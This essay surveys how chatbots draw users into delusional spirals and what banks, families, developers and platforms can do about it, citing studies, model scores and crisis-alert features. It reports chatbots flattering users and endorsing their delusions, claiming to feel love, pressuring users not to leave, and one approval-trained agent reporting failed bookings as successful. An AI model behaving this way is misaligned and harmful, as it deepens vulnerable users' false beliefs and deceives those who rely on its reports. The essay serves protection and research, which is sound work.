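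A restriction order can help only when there is a fraudster, as in the Musk case, where fraudsters used AI. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025) defines a scammer as a *person* whom police believe to be involved in a scam offence and who has interacted with the victim remotely. An order couldn't have helped James, who spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT, because ChatGPT isn't a person and no criminal was involved.

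Extending the law to cases like his would be risky. Because the law requires a crime, the police have something to investigate besides whether the purchase was wise. If they could freeze an account because a chatbot had encouraged the spending, they would have to judge people's business plans, religions and love affairs. A short bank delay for large, unusual payments seems better, since it does little harm if the user turns out to be right.

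**Blocking the chatbot itself rarely works for long**, because the user can open it on another device. A bank account is much harder to replace. An AI agent's permissions are also much harder to replace, because the services that grant them, such as an email provider, can cancel them.

Relatives usually have no right to limit a user's money, access or AI agent themselves. Logging into another adult's account without permission is a crime in many countries, even for a spouse. Relatives can protect their own accounts, remove their cards from shared devices, and ask the bank what it can do about a joint account. They can also report a suspicion to the user's own bank, which may act even if it can't tell them anything. Anything else requires the user's agreement, a power of attorney or a court order.

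Getting the user to agree may be easier than it sounds, because limiting the agent's powers doesn't require giving up the relationship. A husband who would never delete his AI companion might accept that it shouldn't be able to spend the mortgage money.

### Limiting an agent that can pay or send messages

Suppose Callum has given an AI agent his bank card and email account, and it is ordering laboratory equipment and writing to physicists on his behalf. Cancelling an order he didn't know about doesn't override any choice he made. But if he approved every order during a manic episode, the case for stopping them depends on his illness.

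These steps assume that he agrees to them or that someone has legal authority to act for him. They are adapted from ordinary practice in banking and computer security.

1. **Stop the money at the bank.** Freeze the card and ask the bank to hold or recall recent payments. The agent may have stored the card number, so deleting the card from its app isn't enough.
2. **Save the record.** Export the agent's history, if this takes only minutes, and save the emails and receipts. Some of this may disappear when the account closes.
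3. **Revoke its credentials where they came from.** When a user connects an agent to an email account, the provider usually issues a *token*, a code that lets the agent in without the password. Changing the password doesn't always cancel the token. Use a device the agent can't control, open the provider's security page, remove the agent's access and end all active sessions. Then change the passwords and cancel any keys the user created for the agent.
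4. **Look for other ways in.** Check for scheduled tasks, email forwarding rules, browser extensions, cryptocurrency wallets and other agents that the first one set up.
5. **Check the result from outside.** Look at the bank statement and the sent mail. Don't rely on the agent's word that it has stopped, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval reported failed bookings as successful.
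6. **Give back only what the user needs.** An agent can draft emails without being able to send them. It can shop with a prepaid card that holds $50.
7. **Require a second approver for the rest.** This might cover payments above a set amount, payments to anyone new, and messages to an employer or a lawyer. The bank or the email system has to enforce the rule. A written instruction telling the agent to ask first isn't a reliable barrier, because the agent may ignore it or the user may change it.
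8. **Keep a record that the agent can't edit.** Have the bank send alerts to the approver's phone, and store a copy of the activity log in an account the agent can't reach. The log should show what the agent did, when, and who approved it.
9. **Set a date to review the limits.** Thirty days is a reasonable start. Write down what would end them, and name someone other than the approver who will listen if the user objects.

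Some banks already offer a version of the seventh step. In Singapore, every holder of a "Joint-All" account must give instructions before money can move. The government wanted to exempt these accounts from restriction orders because scammers are less likely to empty them, but the banks said the exemption would be too hard to implement.

The person approving a payment should see the payee and amount as the bank shows them, because an agent's summary might describe a payment to a stranger as "research costs". A controlling partner could use the approver role to cut off the user's money or read their messages. The user should therefore choose the approver where possible, and the approver should see only the transactions that need approval.

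A delay may be enough for messages. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. If the email system had held those messages overnight, some of the users might have deleted them in the morning.

**There is almost no direct evidence on whether these limits protect affected users.** The studies of manipulation described so far mostly examined conversations, and the cases of delusional spirals mostly involve people who sent emails and made payments themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents spend money in ways their users later regret, or tested these limits with someone who is attached to the agent. A second approver may catch a disastrous payment, or may start approving everything because most requests are routine. The user may also soon restore the agent's access or find money elsewhere, as the woman in the Musk case did when she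 turned to selling her home after her accounts froze. A useful trial could assign willing users to different limits and compare their losses, how often they got round the limits, and whether they stayed on good terms with the person who approved their payments.

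## Changing what the system says

Limits on an affected user's money or AI agent contain the damage but do not change the conversation. When the user is talking to a chatbot, its developer can also change what the chatbot says.

### What a developer can change

The logs and farewell experiments suggest five changes. The replies in this table are invented.

| Change | Instead of | The chatbot could write |
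|---|---|---|
| No guilt at goodbye | "Already? I'll be so lonely." | "Goodnight, Ruth." |
| No claims of feeling | "I love you, and I'm afraid they'll delete me." | "I can write loving words, but they aren't evidence that I feel anything." |
| Steady disagreement with false beliefs | "Your friends are jealous of your theory." | "I still don't think the theory works, for the reason I gave yesterday." |
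| Encouragement of other relationships | "Nobody understands you like I do." | "What did your sister think when you showed her?" |
| Natural endings | "Wait, there's one more thing..." | "That answers your question, so this is a good place to stop." |

Adler also wants the system to be honest about what it can do. He describes a distressed man who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, which it can't do. The man later died in a confrontation with police. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them truthfully.

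How the system responds when users say goodbye is probably the easiest thing to change, since at least one companion app already lets people leave without pressing them to stay. Getting the system to disagree consistently is much harder, especially on the subjects affected users tend to talk about. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures Simon Willison quoted in May 2026.

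### How a rational user can spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and three colleagues test mathematically whether a sensible person would see through the flattery. Their simulated user is *Bayesian*, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

Suppose she is wondering whether a theory of hers is right. It's wrong, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

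1. She gives an opinion. If she is 70% confident in the theory, she has a 70% chance of saying it's right.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the theory if the theory is right, and a 40% chance if it's wrong.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, and makes it up if necessary.
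4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

A setting called π (pi) controls how often the chatbot is sycophantic. At π = 0.3, for example, it is sycophantic in 30% of rounds and impartial in the rest.

Say she gives the opinion that the theory is right, and the chatbot reports favourable evidence. Her update is:

odds after = odds before × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%. A second favourable report raises it to 69%, and once she has heard twelve more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, she is over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

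Her arithmetic is fine, but she has misjudged the chatbot. If it flatters her every time, it would have supported any idea, so its reports are not evidence for her theory and she should have stayed at 50%. Instead she grows more confident, voices the theory more often, and gets more support for it.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even with a chatbot that flattered the user in only 10% of rounds, and when it did so in every round, half of the users spiralled. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm at every level, so the harm from flattery doesn't come only from the falsehoods it involves.

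### Why the two remedies only help

**Restricting the chatbot to true statements** lowered the rate of spirals, but a flattering chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. With the model's numbers, there is a 64% chance that at least one of two pieces of evidence about a wrong theory will support it.

Restricting the chatbot to true evidence does more for users who are still unsure than for those who are nearly convinced. If the chatbot always flatters and can make things up, a user who is more than 50% confident in the theory will tend to hear more for it than against it. If the chatbot can only select true evidence, that threshold works out at about 71%, and below it the evidence tends to pull her back towards the truth. The families in this situation are mostly dealing with someone who is nearly convinced.

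**Telling the user about sycophancy** also helped. In this version she knows the chatbot may be flattering her, but not how often, so she works that out from its replies while she judges the theory. If it flatters her nearly all the time, she soon notices and discounts its replies. The warning protects her less when it flatters her in 10% to 50% of rounds, because its replies are informative often enough to be worth listening to and she can't tell which ones to ignore.

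Even with the remedies combined, spirals stayed above the baseline when the chatbot flattered the user in at least 20% of rounds. When the user knew about sycophancy, a chatbot that flattered truthfully did more harm than one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

Real people may also notice the flattery and not mind. Allan Brooks came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic but kept using it. A participant in a study that Chandra and colleagues cite described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

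The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or illness, but it can't show how many real spirals start this way. The simulated user has no one else to ask, such as a sister or a physicist. Chandra and colleagues treat her as an upper limit on how well people can resist. That seems too strong, because someone who stubbornly ignores chatbots would do better than a perfect reasoner who trusts one. Their main recommendation, that developers need to reduce sycophancy itself, still follows.

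### How newer models handle real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers have done so. It used 589 passages, mostly of about 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. A model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. For the following message, the researchers used the original log rather than the model's earlier replies, so every model got the same history. GPT-5.1 judged each reply for 16 behaviours.

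The table gives the share of replies that showed four of them.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85% | 81% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
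| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 20% | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 37% |

The top row makes every row below it look good because the researchers picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would be an improvement. Even GPT-4o, which wrote much of the original material, did far better when it answered again. GPT-4o's second attempt is the fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 did much better than that.

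Progress elsewhere was patchy. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the newer of Google's two small Flash-Lite models endorsed them more often than the older one. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Flattery has been hard to reduce, and GPT-5.4 still praised or affirmed the user in 62% of replies on the passages chosen to test for flattery.

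Letting a model reason before answering made no reliable difference. In one case, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but then concluded that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

These scores warrant some caution. An OpenAI model assigned them and OpenAI's models scored highest, though the gaps are probably too wide for bias to explain. The test also left out the memory features that many chatbots now have, and developers have since released newer models.

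### What a long conversation does to a model

Longer histories made GPT-5.4 worse. With 350 earlier messages added, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41% of replies, up from 30%.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) found that conversation history can also have the opposite effect. One of the researchers had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. Five models then answered the same messages from Lee, including one about stopping his medication, after seeing none of that conversation, 50 turns of it or all of it. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and, separately, for safety.

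GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the start. But GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. Without any history, GPT-5.2 had sometimes taken Lee's claims for philosophy or metaphor, but the history gave it evidence that he was getting worse.

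The two studies may be consistent if some conversation history helps a good model recognise the problem but much more history makes its responses worse. Claude's safety score did slip to 2.47 with the full conversation, but that could be chance, since each model answered each message only once and the study used only one invented user, Lee.

Gemini's replies to Lee show why good advice alone isn't enough for a developer to aim for. When Lee wanted to stop his mood stabilisers, Gemini urged him to keep taking them, saying they would help him catalogue glitches in the simulation. That argument might keep him on his medication for a while, but it also confirms his delusion, and it stops working as soon as he decides that the chatbot has misunderstood the simulation's rules.

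**Models seem to follow their own earlier replies.** Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed logs from 19 harmed users. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes further ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve, so it built up when delusional messages came close together. On average, this self-influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion. No other influence, including the chatbot's on the user, raised the odds of a delusional message by more than about half.

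The analysis relies on the order of messages, which doesn't prove that one caused another. Still, the analysis is a good reason to test whether a model avoids bad replies and, as Mehta and colleagues recommend, whether it can recover after giving one.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that models have difficulty recovering once they have started affirming a user's delusions. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) interrupted conversations between models and simulated users by telling the model to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, or asking it to assess the conversation so far. Each time, the model openly disagreed with the user, then drifted back to agreement within a few turns once the user returned to the subject, though it criticised the same claims correctly when given them on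 their own.

Most of these tests used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and Luthra hasn't tested his explanation that the model's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. If he's right, a relative who persuades a user to type "be honest with me" may get one good answer before the model goes back to agreeing with the user.

Corrections made on every turn look more promising. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can amplify delusional language over many turns, and that giving the model a running score of that language reduced or reversed the effect.

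The content of the instruction matters too. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with distressed users, some of whom also had delusions. The model confirmed fewer delusions when asked to assess whether the user was delusional and plan its reply accordingly, but not when asked to assess the user's distress before replying. However, the models that most needed this instruction were also unreliable at spotting delusions.

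A developer could instead break the loop by ending a very long conversation and starting a new one without the old text. Brooks got his straight answer from Gemini in a new chat. But a chatbot's memory can carry the problem into the new conversation. Of the kinds of context that Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested, stored user profiles increased agreement most, by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new conversation would therefore have to leave out the profile too, and nobody seems to have tried this with affected users.

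### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Lawmakers have preferred the simpler remedy of reminding users that they aren't talking to a human. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to do this at least every three hours of continuous use. California requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors.

Supporters can point out that the reminders are true and easy to add, and that some people do get confused. There is also evidence that a message appeals less to people when they know an AI wrote it. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

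The same finding worries opponents. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, argue that most companion users already know they are talking to a machine. Reminding an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human may just make them lonelier. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up when Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, was using it. He became deeply attached to one of the characters and died by suicide in 2024. One death can't show that notices never help, but believing a reply came from an AI also didn't weaken its influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

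**For many affected users, the reminder also corrects a belief they don't hold.** James, who wanted to free ChatGPT, thought it was a conscious being but never thought it was human, so a notice saying "this is not a human" is consistent with what he believed. A notice that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would be more relevant, and the simulation by Chandra and colleagues gives some reason to expect a modest benefit.

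No trial seems to have tested repeated reminders on people in a delusional spiral, so both sides rely mostly on evidence from related situations. The chatbot's own messages probably matter more than a banner, because a notice every three hours can do little to counter a companion that professes its love every few minutes.

Developers don't agree on what the system should write instead. When Lee declared his love in his first message, Claude Opus 4.5 replied, "I can't give you a confident yes or no." Anthropic's guidelines allow Claude to acknowledge uncertainty about consciousness. This is philosophically defensible, but Nicholls and colleagues think it can get in the way of clinical judgement. With 50 turns of conversation history, Claude was much firmer and called itself a mirror of Lee's own ideas. A developer could ask for that firmness earlier, because a model can express uncertainty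 about machine consciousness in general and still refuse to encourage a romance.

### Whether sudden coldness helps

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold and rigid. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may experience such a change as if a partner had turned hostile overnight.

Changing what the system says could have the effect a family hopes for, as when Brooks's chatbot reversed itself, though Gemini had already shaken his belief by then. But a user who isn't ready to doubt may decide that the company has silenced the "real" persona and take a saved description of it to another chatbot. If that chatbot endorses delusions in most of its replies, as Grok 4.20 did in the replay test, switching to a safer model will have made things worse for her. Nobody knows how many users would do this and how many would lose interest.

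A system may not need to be cold to be safe. Nicholls and colleagues rated warmth separately from safety. Of the five models, GPT-4o was the least warm and one of the riskiest, while Claude was both very warm and very safe. Aquilina and colleagues found that failures to intervene were associated with accepting the user's premises, not with sympathy for the user's feelings. LEAP makes the same distinction for relatives.

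Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2025 that training models to be warmer made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Developers who want models to be both warm and reliable will also have to train them to disagree with users who are wrong, and check that they still do so after being made warmer.

The safer models in the Lee experiment also handled the change of course with some care. GPT-5.2 told Lee that it should have redirected him sooner and said, "That's on me, and I'm sorry for that." This gives the user a reason for the change other than betrayal or censorship. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, the model refused and instead drafted one that asked them for support. Lee was fictional, so we don't know whether a real user would have sent it. By contrast, one model in *AI induced psychosis*, Tim Hua's 2025 test of several models, replied, "What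 you need right now is not validation, but immediate clinical help." That may be right in an emergency, but a user can easily close the message.

### Why training pulls the other way

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they'll prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

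Training a chatbot on people's preferences can turn a small preference into a strong habit. If people choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, a chatbot that only maximises its score will agree nearly always, because the agreeable answer scores higher every time. Developers limit how far this training can move a model, which weakens the tendency to agree but doesn't reverse it. Ratings from ordinary users strengthen it, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update.

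Overcorrecting is also possible. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that recent models quibble even when a plain "yes" would be correct. This is one user's impression, but it matters here if he's right, because users learn as little from automatic objections as from automatic praise.

Some alternatives to immediate approval already exist:

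- **Expert judgement.** OpenAI had more than 170 clinicians help to write and assess answers for users in distress, and reported in October 2025 that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65% to 80%. The company set the standard and did the measuring.
- **Written principles.** A model can grade answers against a document such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. This makes the standard public, but the grader may share the chatbot's blind spots.
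- **Ratings made in hindsight.** Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained models in 2025 on ratings from evaluators who had first seen the simulated consequences of the advice. People who used those models were better at reaching their goals than people who used models trained on immediate ratings.

Adding a filter to approval training is less reliable. Williams, Carroll and colleagues used another model to remove harmful answers during training. This worked in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

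Hindsight may work less well with affected users, because Anthropic's study of Claude found that people can act on a false belief and still rate the conversation highly. They might give the same rating a month later. People who have recovered could be better judges, and a developer could pay them, alongside clinicians, to rate replies to conversations like their own.

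## Finding affected users and bringing in other people

A user may need someone to drive him to a doctor or sit up with him at night, which a chatbot can't do even if it stops flattering him. Somebody has to notice that he needs this help, but his family may know only that he seems tired. The platform may have months of his conversations, but it would have to pick them out from those of all its other users, very few of whom are in trouble.

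### How many people there are to find

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15% send messages that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that, out of 800 million weekly users, 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of the attachment. Some users belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added together.

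OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that weekly users had grown to more than 900 million but gave no new rates. By September 2026 the company claimed over a billion, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). If the 2025 rates still held, about 700,000 of those people would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show signs of strong attachment. Those rates may well not apply now, because OpenAI has since replaced its models, and it warned at the time that better measurement could change the estimates significantly.

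None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so many of the 560,000 would probably have been ill anyway. The estimate also leaves out people who are being manipulated but have no psychosis or mania, such as a widower sending money to a fraudster.

The rates may be higher on companion apps. Replika's internal research found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with physical or mental health problems, including bipolar disorder and trauma, according to a business school case study cited in Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship*.

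### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a platform with 800 million weekly users builds a detector that catches 90% of the 560,000 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That sounds accurate, but "everyone else" is 799 million people. The detector would produce 504,000 correct flags and 8 million false alarms, so only about 6% of its flags would be right:

share of flags that are right = (0.0007 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0007 × 0.9 + 0.9993 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06

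| Healthy users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 504,000 | 8 million | 6% |
| 0.1% | 504,000 | 800,000 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 504,000 | 80,000 | 86% |

Catching more of the true cases would barely increase the share of flagged users who are true cases. With 1% of healthy users wrongly flagged, that share would be only 6.5% even if a detector caught all 560,000. To raise it, the platform has to wrongly flag fewer healthy users or screen a group in which the problem is more common. On a companion app where 1% of users had these signs, about 48% of the users flagged by the first detector in the table would be true cases.

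The accuracy figures are invented, but OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Those false positives cast some doubt on the 0.07% figure. Software that wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy users would give a raw rate above 0.07% even if nobody was ill. So either OpenAI's software makes very few such mistakes or the company corrected for them, and OpenAI doesn't explain which in the post.

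Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but this takes a large staff. If each flagged conversation takes five minutes to read, the first detector's 8.5 million flags a week would take about 17,700 full-time reviewers. The second detector in the table would need about 2,700. Suppose these reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. Just over half of the cases they confirm from the first detector's flags would then be true, compared with about 92% from the second's.

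That is optimistic, because it assumes that people and software make different mistakes. If the software misclassifies a novelist's draft, a reviewer with five minutes to read it may make the same mistake.

A platform can also check what its own chatbot is writing, which doesn't require diagnosing anyone. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks during his spiral. These tools make mistakes too, as did the one that labelled the 19 harmed users' logs. But if the platform responds to a flag by correcting the chatbot, a false alarm does the user very little harm and doesn't involve their family.

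### Matching the response to the certainty

A response is worth making if it helps users who need it more than it harms those who don't. When 6% of flags are correct, there are about 16 false alarms for each correct flag, so the benefit to one ill user has to outweigh the harm of bothering 16 healthy ones. When 39% are correct, there are about 1.6 false alarms for each correct flag.

| How sure the platform is | What it could do | What a mistake costs |
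|---|---|---|
| About 6% of flags are right | Switch to a more careful model, leave old chats out of its memory, suggest a break | A slightly duller conversation |
| About 39% are right | Offer a live chat with a crisis worker, or have a trained reviewer read the conversation | A puzzled user, or a stranger reading private messages |
| A reviewer agrees there is serious danger | Alert a person the user has chosen | A frightened friend and an embarrassed user |
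| Someone's life is in immediate danger | Call emergency services | Police at the door of someone who was writing fiction |

The rows aren't strict, because the stakes matter as well as the odds. A platform might reasonably offer a crisis worker to someone who has a 6% chance of being suicidal, since the user can decline. It shouldn't alert that person's mother on the same evidence. Alerting a family member for every flag from the first detector would mean sending about 8 million mistaken messages a week.

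Offering to connect a user with a crisis worker is different from displaying a phone number. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, spent months confiding in a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry, and died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and human therapist didn't know how bad things were. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the chatbot recommended 988, the American crisis line, but it's unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

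A button that opens a chat with such a person would be easier to use than a phone number. But crisis lines would need many more staff. The 988 line received roughly 100,000 contacts a week on average in its first three years, whereas OpenAI's estimate implies 1.2 million suicidal users a week worldwide. Crisis workers may also not be the right people to help someone like Brooks, who thought during his spiral that he was saving the world.

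### What companies have introduced

By October 2025, OpenAI had started suggesting breaks during long sessions and moving sensitive conversations from its other models to safer ones. The main results in OpenAI's post about these changes measure how well the model replied. The post doesn't report whether users took breaks or benefited from them.

Since then OpenAI has tried to detect danger that builds up gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes that a separate model writes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats. Suppose a user says on Monday that his family would be better off without him, and on Thursday asks an ordinary-looking question about his medication. With the summary, ChatGPT can connect the two. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety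 concerns.

In the company's tests across several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The cases were simulated, and without the starting rates it's hard to know how good these results are. A 50% improvement could take a model from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

Safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and violence. OpenAI said it might extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but didn't mention delusions or dependence. A user who is delighted because he believes he has broken the world's encryption may never trigger a safety summary.

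The same gap limits Trusted Contact, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May. The feature adapts an idea that American brokerage firms use. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

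This fits the table fairly well, because software flags the case, a person checks it, and the alert goes only to someone the user picked. Its weakness is that the user has to set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned. When a colleague with a new account asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. An OpenAI spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

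Anthropic has a simpler system for Claude. Its software looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and displays a banner with local helplines, without notifying relatives.

### Whether the alerts work

The best independent evidence is about teenagers. Parents who link their OpenAI account to their child's can receive alerts about self-harm, violence and, since August 2026, eating disorders. OpenAI also tells them if it has deactivated the child's account over violent threats.

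Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts between July and September 2026. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents, and played four teenagers in crisis for anything from under five minutes to an hour. The messages were explicit from the start, but no parent received an alert.

Longer tests produced a few alerts. Testers entered 990 prompts on one linked account over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. On another account, after the August update, two more arrived within an hour of testing on suicide and eating disorders. Later messages on these topics triggered no further alerts.

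OpenAI told the testers that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. That could explain some of the missing alerts on the new accounts, but not all, because some of those accounts had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

That's a guess, since there were only four alerts in total, but OpenAI does have a reason to design the system this way. It has so many users that even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. Waiting for a repeated pattern helps avoid alarming parents whose child once quoted a song lyric, but it is likely to miss a first disclosure, which may be the only one. Common Sense Media reports that some AI mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar messages, but those apps have far fewer users and probably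 a higher proportion in crisis.

Alerts to parents may have become faster. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media recalls that alerts in November 2025 took between 24 and more than 48 hours, if they came at all. OpenAI says full-time employees review every flag before a parent hears about it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the messages.

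All of this measures whether an alert arrives. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that OpenAI should first have tried the alerts on a small group to see whether the teenagers ended up better off. A company could run such a trial by turning on alerts for a random subset of families who volunteer, then comparing how the teenagers in both groups are doing some months later.

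### Why alerts can backfire

Many people tell a chatbot things because it won't tell anyone else. If they learn that it might, some will stop confiding in it, and the platform will lose their trust and the evidence it needs to find affected users. Therapists also break confidence when a life is in danger, and people still talk to them, but a therapist explains the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment. A user who first learns of a chatbot's limits during a crisis may feel betrayed. OpenAI reduces this risk by asking users to opt in and warning them before any alert.

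Secrecy can also do harm. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that talking to the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to people. Trusted Contact didn't exist then, and Rottenberg might not have used it. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up because they often believe they are a burden.

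In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, so someone deep in a delusional spiral could do so as soon as the contact began to doubt the chatbot. Users could instead agree, while well, to wait a week before they can remove a contact. The delay would need an exception for users who say they're afraid of that person.

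Alerting a relative can put the user in danger. Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers, one of whom lived with an abusive father and wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." A reviewer could receive the same message from a real child and have an hour to decide whether to alert a parent, knowing nothing about the family. Adults can choose a safe contact, although a controlling partner may insist on being the contact. Children have less choice because the alert goes to whichever parent linked the account. Letting a child name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would help.

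Alerts might also drive people to services with less monitoring. James, who wanted to free ChatGPT, had already bought a computer for it, and nobody reviews conversations with a model running at home. When OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models in September 2025, some users who loved GPT-4o noticed and were furious. Nobody has published figures on how many people leave after an intervention or where they go.

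This objection seems strongest against alerts for emotional attachment. Most of those 1.2 million people are in no immediate danger, and many already fear ridicule. A platform would help them more by changing what the chatbot writes than by telling anyone. The objection is much weaker when someone is about to die, because the risk of telling no one is then greater than the risk that the person moves to a worse chatbot.

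In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Jared Moore and his colleagues suggest that platforms monitor conversations more closely, with filters that flag potentially harmful ones and clear rules for bringing in help when a user may become violent or suicidal. They acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle to the filters.

### Letting relatives report a concern

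The alerts described so far go from the company to the family. OpenAI's announcements of these features don't mention any way for a relative to report concern about an adult. A report from someone who knows the user could solve much of the false-alarm problem, because it would direct the platform to a specific account.

Suppose that only one report in 20 concerns a user with signs of psychosis or mania, and that the rest come from relatives who are mistaken or spiteful. Out of 1,000 reports, the detector that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people would flag 45 users correctly and about 10 wrongly. About 83% of its flags would be right, compared with 6% when it searches everyone. The true figure would be lower if something about healthy users, such as an unusual religion, both worried their relatives and caused the detector to flag them.

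A report could work like this:

1. The relative gives the user's email address or phone number and describes what has changed, such as sleep or spending.
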